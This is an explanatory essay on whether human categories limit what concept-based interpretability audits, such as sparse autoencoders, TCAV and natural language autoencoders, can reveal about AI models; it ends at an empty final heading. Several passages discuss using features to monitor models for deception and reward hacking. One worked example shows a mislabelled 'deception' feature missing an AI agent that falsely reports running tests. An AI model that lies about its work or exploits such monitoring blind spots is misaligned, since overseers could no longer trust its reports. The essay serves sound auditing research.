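# Whether human category structure limits what concept-based model audits can reveal

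## What a concept-based audit is and where human categories enter it

A concept-based audit explains an AI model's behaviour through the model's internal features, which the auditor describes in human terms. Developers and outside researchers run such audits to catch problems that a model's answers alone may not reveal, such as a readiness to deceive. The auditor has to translate the long lists of numbers a model computes with into words like "deception" or "stripes". Researchers disagree about how much information this translation loses, and about whether what is lost depends on the categories people already have.

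In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) split the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, into millions of components. To find out what a component stood for, they read the texts on which it was most active. One component, for example, was most active on fawning dialogue, such as a servant assuring a ruler that his wisdom is beyond question, so they named it "sycophantic praise". If the name is right, turning the component up should make the model flatter people. To test this, they held it at five times its highest observed value and told the model that they had come up with a new saying, "Stop and smell the roses". Without the change, Sonnet replied that the idiom is old and well known, but with the component turned up, it called the user an unmatched genius.

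In this small but complete audit, a person read some texts, picked a word for them, and ran a test based on that word. The word still left some cases unclear. Templeton and colleagues found separate components for sarcastic praise and for "yeah, me too" empathy, and an ordinary speaker could reasonably count either as flattery or leave it out.

### The basic terms

An *activation* is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one piece of input, such as a word or part of a word. The list defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *feature*, such as the flattery component, is a pattern in activations, often a direction in that space, that responds to some property of the input or affects the output.

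A *category* is a set of things that a person or a model treats as alike, and a *concept* is whatever sorts things into categories. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, loosely relate concepts to groupings of similar examples. Inside a model, they treat a concept as a vector that represents the activations those examples produce. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, use the word more narrowly to mean a human-understandable description of a pattern the model has learned. Their usage rules out by definition that a model could have a concept people fail to understand, but whether it could is a question that needs evidence. The term *machine concept* leaves that question open because it means a grouping a model uses, whether or not people have a word or category for it.

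Two further terms come from psychology. The *basic level* is the level of generality people name first and fastest. For example, most people who see a beagle call it a dog before they call it an animal or a beagle. *Typicality* is how good an example of its category a thing seems to be. A robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, and the most typical case is called the prototype. Some model features are graded in a similar way. Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that is most active on mentions of the bridge and weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues suggest that central examples may activate a feature more than related ideas do, but they also say the weak activity may come from flaws in their method of splitting the model into features.

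### Four kinds of tool

The oldest of the four is now mostly history. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, for image classifiers. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a classifier relies on stripes when it recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped things (some of the original experiments used only 30, from a search engine) and a batch of random pictures. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two groups, and the direction at right angles to its dividing boundary becomes the concept vector, $v_C$. Next she takes photographs of zebras and works out, for each one, whether the zebra score would rise if the activation moved slightly in the direction of "striped":

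$$S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation for picture $x$, and $h$ turns an activation into a zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is above zero. A set of unrelated pictures also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

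Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built human concepts into the model instead of looking for them afterwards. The model computes $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input into scores on a fixed list of concepts and $f$ predicts the answer from those scores alone. For knee X-rays, the model graded arthritis using 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For bird photographs, it used 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to choose among 200 species. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an image artefact can correct that score and see how the grade changes.

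On the X-rays, the restriction did not increase error. The best bottleneck models had an average error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an unrestricted network. On the birds, a bottleneck model whose two halves Koh and colleagues trained separately misidentified the species 24% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the unrestricted network. When they trained the halves together, which let the model adjust its version of the concepts to suit the task, the error fell to 19.9%. One possible explanation is that the attribute list leaves out something useful for telling birds apart, although the labels were also noisy.

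*Measuring What Matters* (2026) offers synthetic benchmarks for concept bottlenecks, and *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a written caption. But the large language models that safety auditors worry about have no bottleneck layer, so auditors need tools that work on unmodified models.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do, and they start without any human list. The flattery feature came from one. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation $a$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

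$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $z_i$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises the gap between $\hat{a}$ and $a$. It also penalises total feature activity, which keeps most of the $z_i$ at zero. The largest dictionary for Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or piece of one). The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

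The entries have no names at first, so researchers usually get *automated labels* by showing a language model the texts on which a feature is most active and asking for a short description. They score a label by having another model predict, from the label alone, where the feature will be active. Scores can be poor. Feldhus and Kopf cite an early project that labelled all 307,200 neurons (individual units) of GPT-2 XL, of which only about 1,000 reached a correlation of 0.8. SAE features do better than neurons on such tests, at least in Sonnet.

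Templeton and colleagues could measure whether the named concept was present when a feature was active, but they had much more trouble measuring whether the feature was active whenever the concept was present. They also note that many features may represent something more specific than their examples reveal. This matters for auditing because a label can do well on the first check while naming a broader category than the feature tracks.

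The newest tools describe activations in free text instead of using a dictionary. Activation oracles are language models that researchers train to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that rebuilds the activation from that text. The auditor reads a few short paragraphs instead of a list of feature strengths. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

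SAEs have stayed in use alongside them. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's methods for Mythos Preview, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted its aim away from decomposing whole networks. It now concentrates on monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model does not put into words, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

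Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that the decomposition is unnecessary because researchers can read a network's own neurons directly, without starting from a list of hypothesised features. Someone would still have to describe in words what each neuron does.

### Where the human categories come in

Human categories enter TCAV and concept bottleneck models before the analysis begins, when someone chooses the concepts. If nobody thinks of a concept, neither tool will test for it. A reasonable guess can also be wrong. Researchers studying Othello-GPT, a model that learned from move sequences in the board game Othello, first looked for features meaning "black has a piece here" and "white has a piece here". Templeton and colleagues recount that the model instead represented whether a piece belonged to the player about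 to move or to the opponent. People can understand that distinction, but the researchers hadn't started with it.

A single omission can be very costly. Yeh and colleagues describe a *completeness score*, which compares how well one can predict the right answers from the concept scores with how well the model itself does, after subtracting chance:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy from the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{model's accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

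A simple example is a model that receives $m$ independent yes-or-no inputs, each equally likely to be on or off, and outputs whether an odd number of them are on. A list with all $m$ inputs scores 1. A list missing any one of them scores 0, because the missing input always decides the answer and the others carry no information about it. Few real models are this brittle, but the example shows that an auditor may have almost all the right concepts and still predict the output no better than chance. It also shows that she can discover that something is missing without knowing what it is.

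SAEs were meant to remove the need to list concepts in advance, and in part they do. While studying a case in which Sonnet falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, Templeton and colleagues looked at the features active just before the answer and found one for internal conflict, which they say they might not have predicted. But nobody reads all 34 million features, and in practice auditors often pick out those whose labels match a worry they already have, which brings the list back at a later stage. *Section 4b*, a summary of the Mythos Preview alignment assessment, describes an automated system that identified features for concepts such as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success), deception and distress, and used them to monitor training transcripts.

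Naming is the weak point of SAEs in particular, because each feature needs a human-readable label. Templeton and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they named one. The feature was active on a misspelt variable in a Python program, so they tested it on misspellings in other programming languages, where it was active, and in English prose, where it was not. This suggested "typos in code", but the feature was also active on division by zero and invalid inputs. They settled on "errors in code" and noted that they had not shown that the feature covers all such errors. Despite this care, every hypothesis they considered was a category programmers already use.

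Researchers named another of Sonnet's features "transit infrastructure" because it is active on trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. This name fits less well, because the feature is also active on wormholes, and weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. The model may be grouping things by whether something passes through or across them, a category for which English has no everyday noun, or the weak activity may be noise. We can't tell which from the label.

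No independent standard shows which way of dividing up the activations is correct. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) point out that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well, and that small changes in training produce very different ones. They therefore test whether an SAE's features can be combined to recover the human concepts in a bottleneck model. They present this as a partial check rather than ground truth, and they allow for extra features. Still, the check gives a dictionary credit for containing the concepts people expected to find, but none for unfamiliar concepts, even if the dictionary is accurate.

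Free-text tools produce the names themselves. An NLA outputs words, and its training starts from summaries that another language model wrote. It can combine words to describe a grouping that has no name, which is hard to do in a three-word label.

All four tools depend on somebody choosing which behaviour to examine. The flattery test used a prompt that invited flattery. If the same feature also changed how the model handled legal documents, that prompt would not have shown it. The feature's effects would then differ from what its activity suggests. Templeton and colleagues list this among the ways they could be misled, though they had seen no instance of it.

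| Tool | Choosing concepts or examples | Naming what turns up | Choosing behaviours to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Depends entirely: the user supplies the examples | Little: the name comes with the examples | The user picks the output to explain |
| Concept bottleneck model | Depends entirely: designers fix the list | Little: the list supplies the names | Designers pick the task |
| SAE with automated labels | In part: auditors choose which features to inspect | Depends entirely | Auditors pick the prompts and the tests |
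| Free-text description | In part: auditors choose which passages to read | Depends entirely: the output is words | Auditors pick the prompts and the tests |

### Two overlapping sets

Kim and colleagues (2017) treated a model's internal states as one space, $E_m$, and human concepts as spanning another, $E_h$. They defined an interpretation as a function from $E_m$ to $E_h$, and accepted that it might fail to explain parts of $E_m$. Later work turned this into a diagram of two overlapping circles, $M$ for the concepts machines have and $H$ for the concepts people have. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) reproduces the diagram. The overlap contains shared concepts, $H - M$ contains those only people have, and $M - H$ contains those only machines have.

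Their example of something in $M - H$ is move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo won. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the move reflected a general pattern people had not thought of. That may be right, but extensive calculation with familiar ideas could also produce a strong, surprising move. Hewitt and colleagues also doubt that the overlap between human and machine concepts is as solid as it looks, since a machine's concept of sentiment may differ from ours. They explicitly take the difference between human and machine concepts as a premise, so the diagram poses the problem but gives no evidence about how much $M - H$ contains or whether any of it matters.

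The boundary of $H$ also depends on what counts as having a concept. "Things that something passes through or across" is outside $H$ if a concept must have a common word, but inside if a phrase is enough. $H$ is larger still if it includes whatever a person could learn with good teaching. In an audit, the practical boundary depends on the tool, because an SAE label of a few words can express far fewer concepts than a paragraph from an NLA.

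Suppose a model's behaviour on some inputs depends on a concept in $M - H$. An audit misses that behaviour if its description omits the concept or replaces it with the nearest human concept, and the auditor makes a wrong prediction as a result. This probably happens sometimes. It is harder to tell whether it happens systematically, meaning that audits miss concepts more often the further they are from human categories, even when the concepts are equally common in the data and equally important to the output.

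The comparison has to be that strict because audits also miss things for reasons unrelated to human category structure. Templeton and colleagues think their dictionaries may contain orders of magnitude fewer features than the full set, and they find that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. An obscure town can be missing just because the dictionary is too small. A larger dictionary should eventually include the town, but it would not fix a feature that is already in the dictionary under the wrong name.

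## The case that human categories limit what audits find

Some researchers expect wrongly named features to be common because they think models and people divide up the world differently. Hewitt and colleagues start from that premise and count the difference as one of three obstacles to understanding a model. If a model's grouping has no human counterpart, an auditor needs some way to refer to it before she can learn what belongs to it. Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for this purpose.

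Auditors must also choose how abstract their description of a model should be. A complete record of a model's arithmetic is exact, but nobody understands a model from reading it. The statement that a chess program will give up pieces for a better position is easy to understand, but too vague to help anyone judge when to trust the program. Hewitt and colleagues think no single level of abstraction between these extremes is right.

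The last is confirmation bias, since researchers hope to find human-like concepts and tend to see them. In 2017 OpenAI reported a single unit, later known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked fairly well whether a sentence was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call its concept $\text{sentiment}_M$, as a reminder that it only partly overlaps with what people mean by sentiment. They also ask why, if researchers had really found concepts of safety inside models, the safety teams at AI companies weren't using them. That question has lost some force now that Anthropic monitors training with features for deception and reward hacking, though a feature can be useful for monitoring without matching the concept in its label.

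*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives an example of researchers using a loose standard to assign human concepts to units. In network dissection, a method from 2017, people outline an object in a picture, and researchers compare the outlined region with the region where a unit is most active. The score is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Researchers credited a unit with a concept at a score of just 0.04, and even the best examples they displayed reached only about 0.3. These scores are for single units rather than SAE features, so they are weak evidence about today's labels. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz, 2022) also concludes that our ability to identify concepts in networks is severely limited. Neither result shows that the unidentified concepts are non-human, since a poor method would miss familiar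 concepts too.

### Why a model might have groupings people lack

Freiesleben's positive argument starts from the fact that most tasks have several solutions. A network that separates sweaters from shoes could use cues that people also notice, such as shape, pleats and shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture typical of sweaters, which people don't rely on, or a background colour that happens to be common in the training pictures. Networks trained for one task often adapt well to another with little new data, which suggests that they learn more than accidents of their training set. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts, and speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

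The number of possible categories makes the speculation look plausible. Even 20 objects have $2^{20}$ subsets, more than a million, and people have words for very few of them. But most of those subsets would be useless for predicting anything, and we can't tell from their number which ones a trained network uses.

Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. *Smartphone* was not a human concept a century ago, and the sweater texture could become one as soon as somebody described it.

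In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) call the problem "concept mismatch". They worry most about fields where AI outperforms people, because there it seems to use features or reasoning that people don't know. For much the same reason, Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as models improve. But superhuman performance is only indirect evidence of unfamiliar concepts, since a model may also outperform people by being faster or remembering more.

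Anwar and colleagues extend the worry to reasoning that a model writes out in ordinary language. If the model's internal concept has no English equivalent, the written explanation may use the closest human concept instead, and may then misrepresent how the model reached its answer. The same could happen when an NLA turns an activation into text. Anwar and colleagues also see an advantage in text, because a person can ask questions and perhaps learn the new concept.

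Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate concepts that are merely unfamiliar from those that people could never grasp. In their notation, the machine-only concepts ($M - H$ in the diagram of overlapping circles) are $C_M \setminus C_H$. People might come to understand some of these through effort, translation or a good explanation. *Alien concepts* are the remainder:

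$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

An alien concept is one that affects a model's computation but that people fundamentally cannot understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability research has to assume such concepts are few or unimportant, though they do not claim to have found one. They conjecture, without arguing for it, that people can understand everything that matters to a model's behaviour.

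Proponents also argue that human assumptions enter a sparse autoencoder (SAE) before anyone names a feature. Whoever trains one assumes that the model's features lie along straight directions and that only a few are active at a time. If the model stores a concept in some other way, the SAE may split it up or blend it with others, so that the labeller never sees the concept as the model represents it.

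### The argument in steps

Together these claims support the following argument:

1. A model sorts some of its inputs by groupings that people lack.
2. Some of those groupings affect what the model does.
3. A concept-based audit can report only groupings that people have.
4. So an audit leaves some of the model's behaviour unreported, or misdescribes it.

The argument has two premises: models use groupings people don't have, and audits can report only groupings people do have. It fails if "have" changes meaning between them. If having a grouping requires a word for it, the first premise is probably true, but the second is false because an audit can describe many unnamed groupings with a phrase. If people have every grouping they could describe or learn, the second premise is true, but the first requires the model to contain concepts that people could neither describe nor learn.

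A more modest version of the argument is that auditors have limited time and labels are short, so in practice an audit reports the groupings that occur to someone, and those tend to be familiar. This version doesn't require models to have alien concepts. If the limit comes from which categories people think of first, better tools or more patient auditors could reduce it.

### How a description can fail

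An auditor may have no label for what a feature does. With an SAE, she can at least see the gap, because she finds a feature that no description fits. But she can't infer that it is a machine concept, since it might be a mixture of unrelated things. Anwar and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how far mixing, concept mismatch or other causes explain uninterpretable features.

A missing concept is harder to notice when the list of concepts is fixed, but it can make the listed concepts appear inconsistent. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, imagine a flat-earther who describes positions by their distance from the North Pole and from the South Pole. She expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. Then somebody dives into the ocean and gets closer to both. She has no concept of depth, so her two concepts seem to contradict each other.

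To detect this in a model, Parisini and colleagues take two known concepts, $r$ and $l$, and a direction $j$ that an SAE has found. They call the three *frustrated* when

$$\operatorname{sign}(Z_{rl}) \neq \operatorname{sign}(S_{rj}\,S_{lj})$$

where $Z_{rl}$ is the similarity between the known concepts, and $S_{rj}$ and $S_{lj}$ are their similarities to the new direction. In the example, the two distances oppose each other, so the left side is negative. Both also oppose depth, so the product on the right is positive. Parisini and colleagues ran 50 simulations of a round world and 50 of a flat one, and found more frustration in the round world ($p = 0.005$). This worked only when they gave more weight to directions that affected the model's prediction. Ordinary geometric similarity did not separate the two worlds. The result suggests that frustration, like a low completeness score, can reveal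 a gap in the list, although depth is of course a concept the researchers already had.

A wrong but familiar label is more dangerous, because nothing looks missing. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) proposes testing a shared label by whether a person can predict how the machine's representation changes when the thing itself changes. For example, someone who deletes the dog from a picture should be able to predict what happens to the "dog" feature. The label is misleading if the person's meaning and the machine's differ greatly, though small differences may do little harm.

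Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated parts of the Sonnet work using public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. Their title, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, refers to a coffee feature that also responds to coffins. One possible explanation is that the feature partly tracks spelling. Ronge and colleagues point out that automated labels rest entirely on the texts where a feature is active, and they ask whether such labels could hide odd activity or dependence on context. Any English speaker can understand a grouping by spelling, so a labeller could mislabel this feature just by preferring meaning, without lacking the concept needed to label it correctly.

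A label can also name the right subject at the wrong level of generality. Suppose a feature tracks firearms but is labeled "weapons". An auditor who finds it inactive on a text about nerve gas may conclude that the model has not represented a weapon. *Abstraction Alignment* (2024) notes that models learn concepts at varying levels of detail, and that testing one concept at a time overlooks how the model relates concepts to each other. Positive tests for both "firearm" and "weapon" would not show whether the model treats one as a kind of the other. The paper's method therefore compares a model's abstractions with an explicit human map of the subject.

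People have both categories, "firearm" and "weapon", so this mistake could be carelessness. It would support the view that human category structure limits audits if labellers tended to choose basic-level labels even when a feature was narrower or broader.

### Grue, and why examples cannot settle a label

The argument goes back to a philosophical puzzle that Nelson Goodman presented in lectures in London in 1953. An object is *grue* if it is green and examined before a certain time $t$, or if it is blue and not examined before $t$. Before $t$, every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second hypothesis implies that emeralds first examined after $t$ will be blue, whereas everybody expects them to be green.

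Mentioning a time $t$ in its definition does not make grue artificial. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to mention $t$ to define "green" in her own words. Goodman (1983) writes in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* that "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." In his view, one prediction is valid and the other is not because of how people have used words to describe and anticipate the world.

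In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1970) calls our sense of similarity, which is older than language, one of our animal endowments. He presumes that natural selection shaped it, insofar as it fits regularities in nature and so leads to successful expectations. It changes as a person matures, and science eventually adopts its own standards of similarity. Biologists, for example, group whales with cows rather than sharks.

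If Quine is right, two auditors may agree on a label because they inherited the same sense of similarity, so their agreement is weak evidence that the model groups things as they do. Using a language model to assign the labels doesn't remove the problem, because it learned from human writing and probably picked up the habits of description that Goodman had in mind.

Here is how the puzzle could arise in an audit. Suppose the 40 texts on which a feature is most active all come from novels. In each, the narrator establishes a fact and a character then lies about it. The obvious label is "deception" (call it $A$). But "a statement that conflicts with something earlier in the text" ($B$) fits just as well. Both labels predict activity on all 40 texts, $D$, so Bayes' rule gives

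$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = 1 \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The examples leave the odds exactly where they were, and so would another 40 of the same kind. The auditor's choice rests on what she found plausible beforehand, and she may never have thought of $B$. On new inputs the labels come apart:

| New input | If the feature tracks deception | If it tracks conflict with earlier text |
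|---|---|---|
| A character denies what the narrator has established | Active | Active |
| A witness honestly corrects her earlier statement | Inactive | Active |
| An AI agent falsely reports that it ran some tests, which the text has not mentioned before | Active | Inactive |

If $B$ is correct, an auditor who relies on the "deception" label will see no activity when the agent lies about the tests, and may conclude that the agent is honest. Ordinary label scoring could easily miss this error, because if the labels disagree on only one in 100 scored texts, "deception" still predicts the other 99 correctly. An agent's working transcripts may contain far more of these disagreements.

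The results of older tools can also depend on which examples the auditor uses. Freiesleben describes an auditor who collects pictures of basketballs to build a concept vector. If basketballs are the only orange objects in her set, the vector may represent orange rather than basketballs. Anwar and colleagues describe an "interpretability illusion", in which a neuron appears to respond to quite different inputs depending on which dataset researchers search for examples.

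Auditors can distinguish between candidate labels by testing inputs on which the labels disagree, such as the honest correction. Templeton and colleagues did this when they tried division by zero on their "typos in code" feature. But someone has to think of a rival label first, which is easy enough for $B$, an ordinary English phrase, and much harder for a grouping that no person would think to make.

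Goodman's puzzle does not show that models use such groupings. If a model groups things by similarity as we do, an auditor who picks the familiar label will usually be right, just as people are right to expect the next emerald to be green. Quine's account gives some reason to hope for this, since a model also learns from regularities in the world.

### Which premises need evidence

It is an empirical question whether models sort inputs by groupings people lack, and whether those groupings affect behaviour, since a network could contain thousands of strange features that hardly change its answers. The premise about what audits can report is partly a matter of definition, but it also depends on how much of a model's activity a label or a paragraph can capture and how much more people can learn to recognise, which are empirical questions. Showing that the limit is systematic rather than occasional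 would require separate evidence.

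## The case that models and people share their categories

Many researchers doubt that models use groupings people lack, at least on a scale that would matter to an audit. One reason is that some categories may fit the world better than others, so that any good learner finds them. Another is that language models learn from human writing. Even if a model does have unnamed groupings, an auditor may be able to describe them in a phrase. The philosopher Donald Davidson also argued that the idea of a way of thinking nobody could translate into ours makes no sense.

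### Categories that the world supplies

A litre of air contains more than $10^{22}$ molecules, but to predict how hard it will push on a piston, a person needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and volume. The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, holds that for most systems, whatever matters about them at a distance also fits into a short summary. Wentworth adds that a wide variety of learners will find roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts people use every day. Auditors need both of these further claims to be true. If learners agreed on summaries that people don't use, auditors would find the same unfamiliar features in every model.

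Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on a cave wall. On this view, pictures and captions are both shadows of one world, so models that learn from either should come to represent it in the same way. They expect this because few representations work for many tasks at once, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

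The simplicity argument gives little reason to expect networks to learn human categories in particular. As with "grue", what counts as simple depends on the starting point, and a network's starting point includes its architecture. Networks could agree with each other because they share a bias that people don't have.

Huh and colleagues also work out what the shared representation would be in an idealised world. Some networks learn by telling observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best such a network can do is to make the similarity of two observations equal, up to a constant, to

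$$K(x_a, x_b) = \log \frac{P(x_a \mid x_b)}{P(x_a)}$$

which is high when one observation makes the other much more likely nearby. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The captions then occur together exactly as often as the pictures do, so a network that sees only pictures and one that reads only captions learn the same similarities. Colour gives some support for this. Huh and colleagues derived similarities between colours from how often they occur together in photographs, and separately from language models, and both roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

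A real caption leaves out most of what is in a picture and could describe many others. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and note that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends the idea that different kinds of model share structure, but calls the Platonic version unmotivated. It points out that the one-to-one assumption already makes the similarities identical for every kind of observation.

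### How much models agree

Two models may use different numbers of dimensions, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model treats as neighbours. The test for pictures and text used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For picture $i$, one lists the $k$ pictures that a vision model places closest to it, and the $k$ captions that a language model places closest to its caption. The score is the share of the two lists that matches:

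$$s_i = \frac{|N_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Averaging over all the pictures gives the *mutual nearest-neighbour* score. With $k = 10$, unrelated models would score about 0.01 and identical ones 1.

Huh and colleagues found that, among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also agreed more with vision models, but the agreement score reached only 0.16, so fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. They leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

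Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that on some measures, models with more dimensions look more alike even when their activations are unrelated. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which picture went with which caption, recalculated the score each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced.

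Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of nearest neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Better language models agree more with vision models about which things are close together, but this trend is much weaker for how far apart things are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one rather than a refutation.

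In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) doubt that even the neighbours match in detail. With only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be another car in both models because there is nothing closer. With millions, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

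When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood along with the collection, always taking the nearest 1%, the agreement between pictures and text was stable. So the models do share broad categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing detail isn't the main reason the models differ on finer categories. Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the trend of more able models agreeing more closely with vision models when ability is measured by reasoning tests.

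The choice of data matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but doubts that the models and their capacity can fully explain the convergence, since a representation also depends on the inputs. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that some of the agreement may reflect spurious correlations. Suppose football pictures have green backgrounds and football captions contain scores. A vision model that groups by green and a language model that groups by numerals would agree about which items are neighbours without sharing a concept of football. Shuffling the captions wouldn't reveal this, because the correlation between green backgrounds and scores is real.

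A shared representation may also have little effect on a model's predictions. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that information about whether an answer was correct carried over between language models well enough for a simple classifier to reach 66% accuracy. Yet removing that information changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions. An auditor who found the information in several models could easily overestimate its importance.

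### Agreement with people

These comparisons between models don't show that models agree with people. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Xeno-Interpretability* that two models could converge on a distinction that people can't adequately describe. They treat the shape of a representation, how many models share it, and whether people can interpret it as separate questions. For example, models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for arithmetic, an unusual geometry even though the category is familiar.

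Brain studies provide more direct evidence, at least for vision. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that as vision models improve, they become more like each other and more like the human visual cortex. The results for language are less clear. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), language models' ratings of meaning predicted brain activity shared by speakers and listeners about as well as human ratings did, but the dimensions of meaning behind the two sets of predictions were organised differently. A good overall match can therefore hide differences in the categories an auditor wants to name.

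Huh and colleagues suggest that models may resemble people because researchers often set out to build systems that think and perform like people. They also expect convergence only in models that do many tasks, because a specialised system may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with a general picture of reality.

Within a few years, models went from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing good poetry and computer code. Their overlap with human concepts has presumably grown too, which may suggest that the remaining gap will close as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen. They point out that a meaningless change to one word in a prompt can still change a model's answer drastically, and people don't know how to reason about why. People also, by definition, don't know how to do what superhuman systems do.

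If models converge on reality, as the Platonic hypothesis proposes, they will stay close to human categories only as long as those categories are the best available. If people still classed whales as fish, a model that learned about whale ancestry would move closer to the truth and further from human categories. Convergence therefore helps auditors mainly if people already have the right categories or can learn them from the model.

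### Categories that come from human text

The argument from training data is more specific to people, so it suits the dispute about audits better. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, explains how a model can pick up meanings from text alone. Words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar surroundings, so a network that learns to predict missing words places such words close together. In an early system called Word2vec, which was given no explicit information about gender or royalty, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave roughly "queen". Practitioners judge how similarly two such systems capture a word's meaning by how far the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

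Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use. Developers then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Pierucci and colleagues, who are looking for concepts people lack, agree that both should create a large overlap between models' concepts and people's. For example, a category close to "lying" helps a model predict what people will write about lying.

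But training a model to predict human text also rewards it for using regularities that no writer intended or noticed. A model could use a mixture of punctuation, sentence length and word choice to guess where a passage came from, and readers might have no category for that mixture. Pierucci and colleagues argue more generally that training can produce intermediate distinctions that are useful for computation but have no natural human meaning. Learning from people therefore makes a model likely to have our categories, but it may have others as well.

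Interpretability research seems to support the view that models and people share categories, since researchers keep finding familiar concepts in models, such as sentiment, refusal and truth. Pierucci and colleagues reply that these findings are a biased sample, because the methods mostly look for human concepts or are credited for finding them. That objection weakens the evidence for shared categories, but it isn't evidence that models have alien concepts, which researchers would also have to find.

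### Phrases for what no word names

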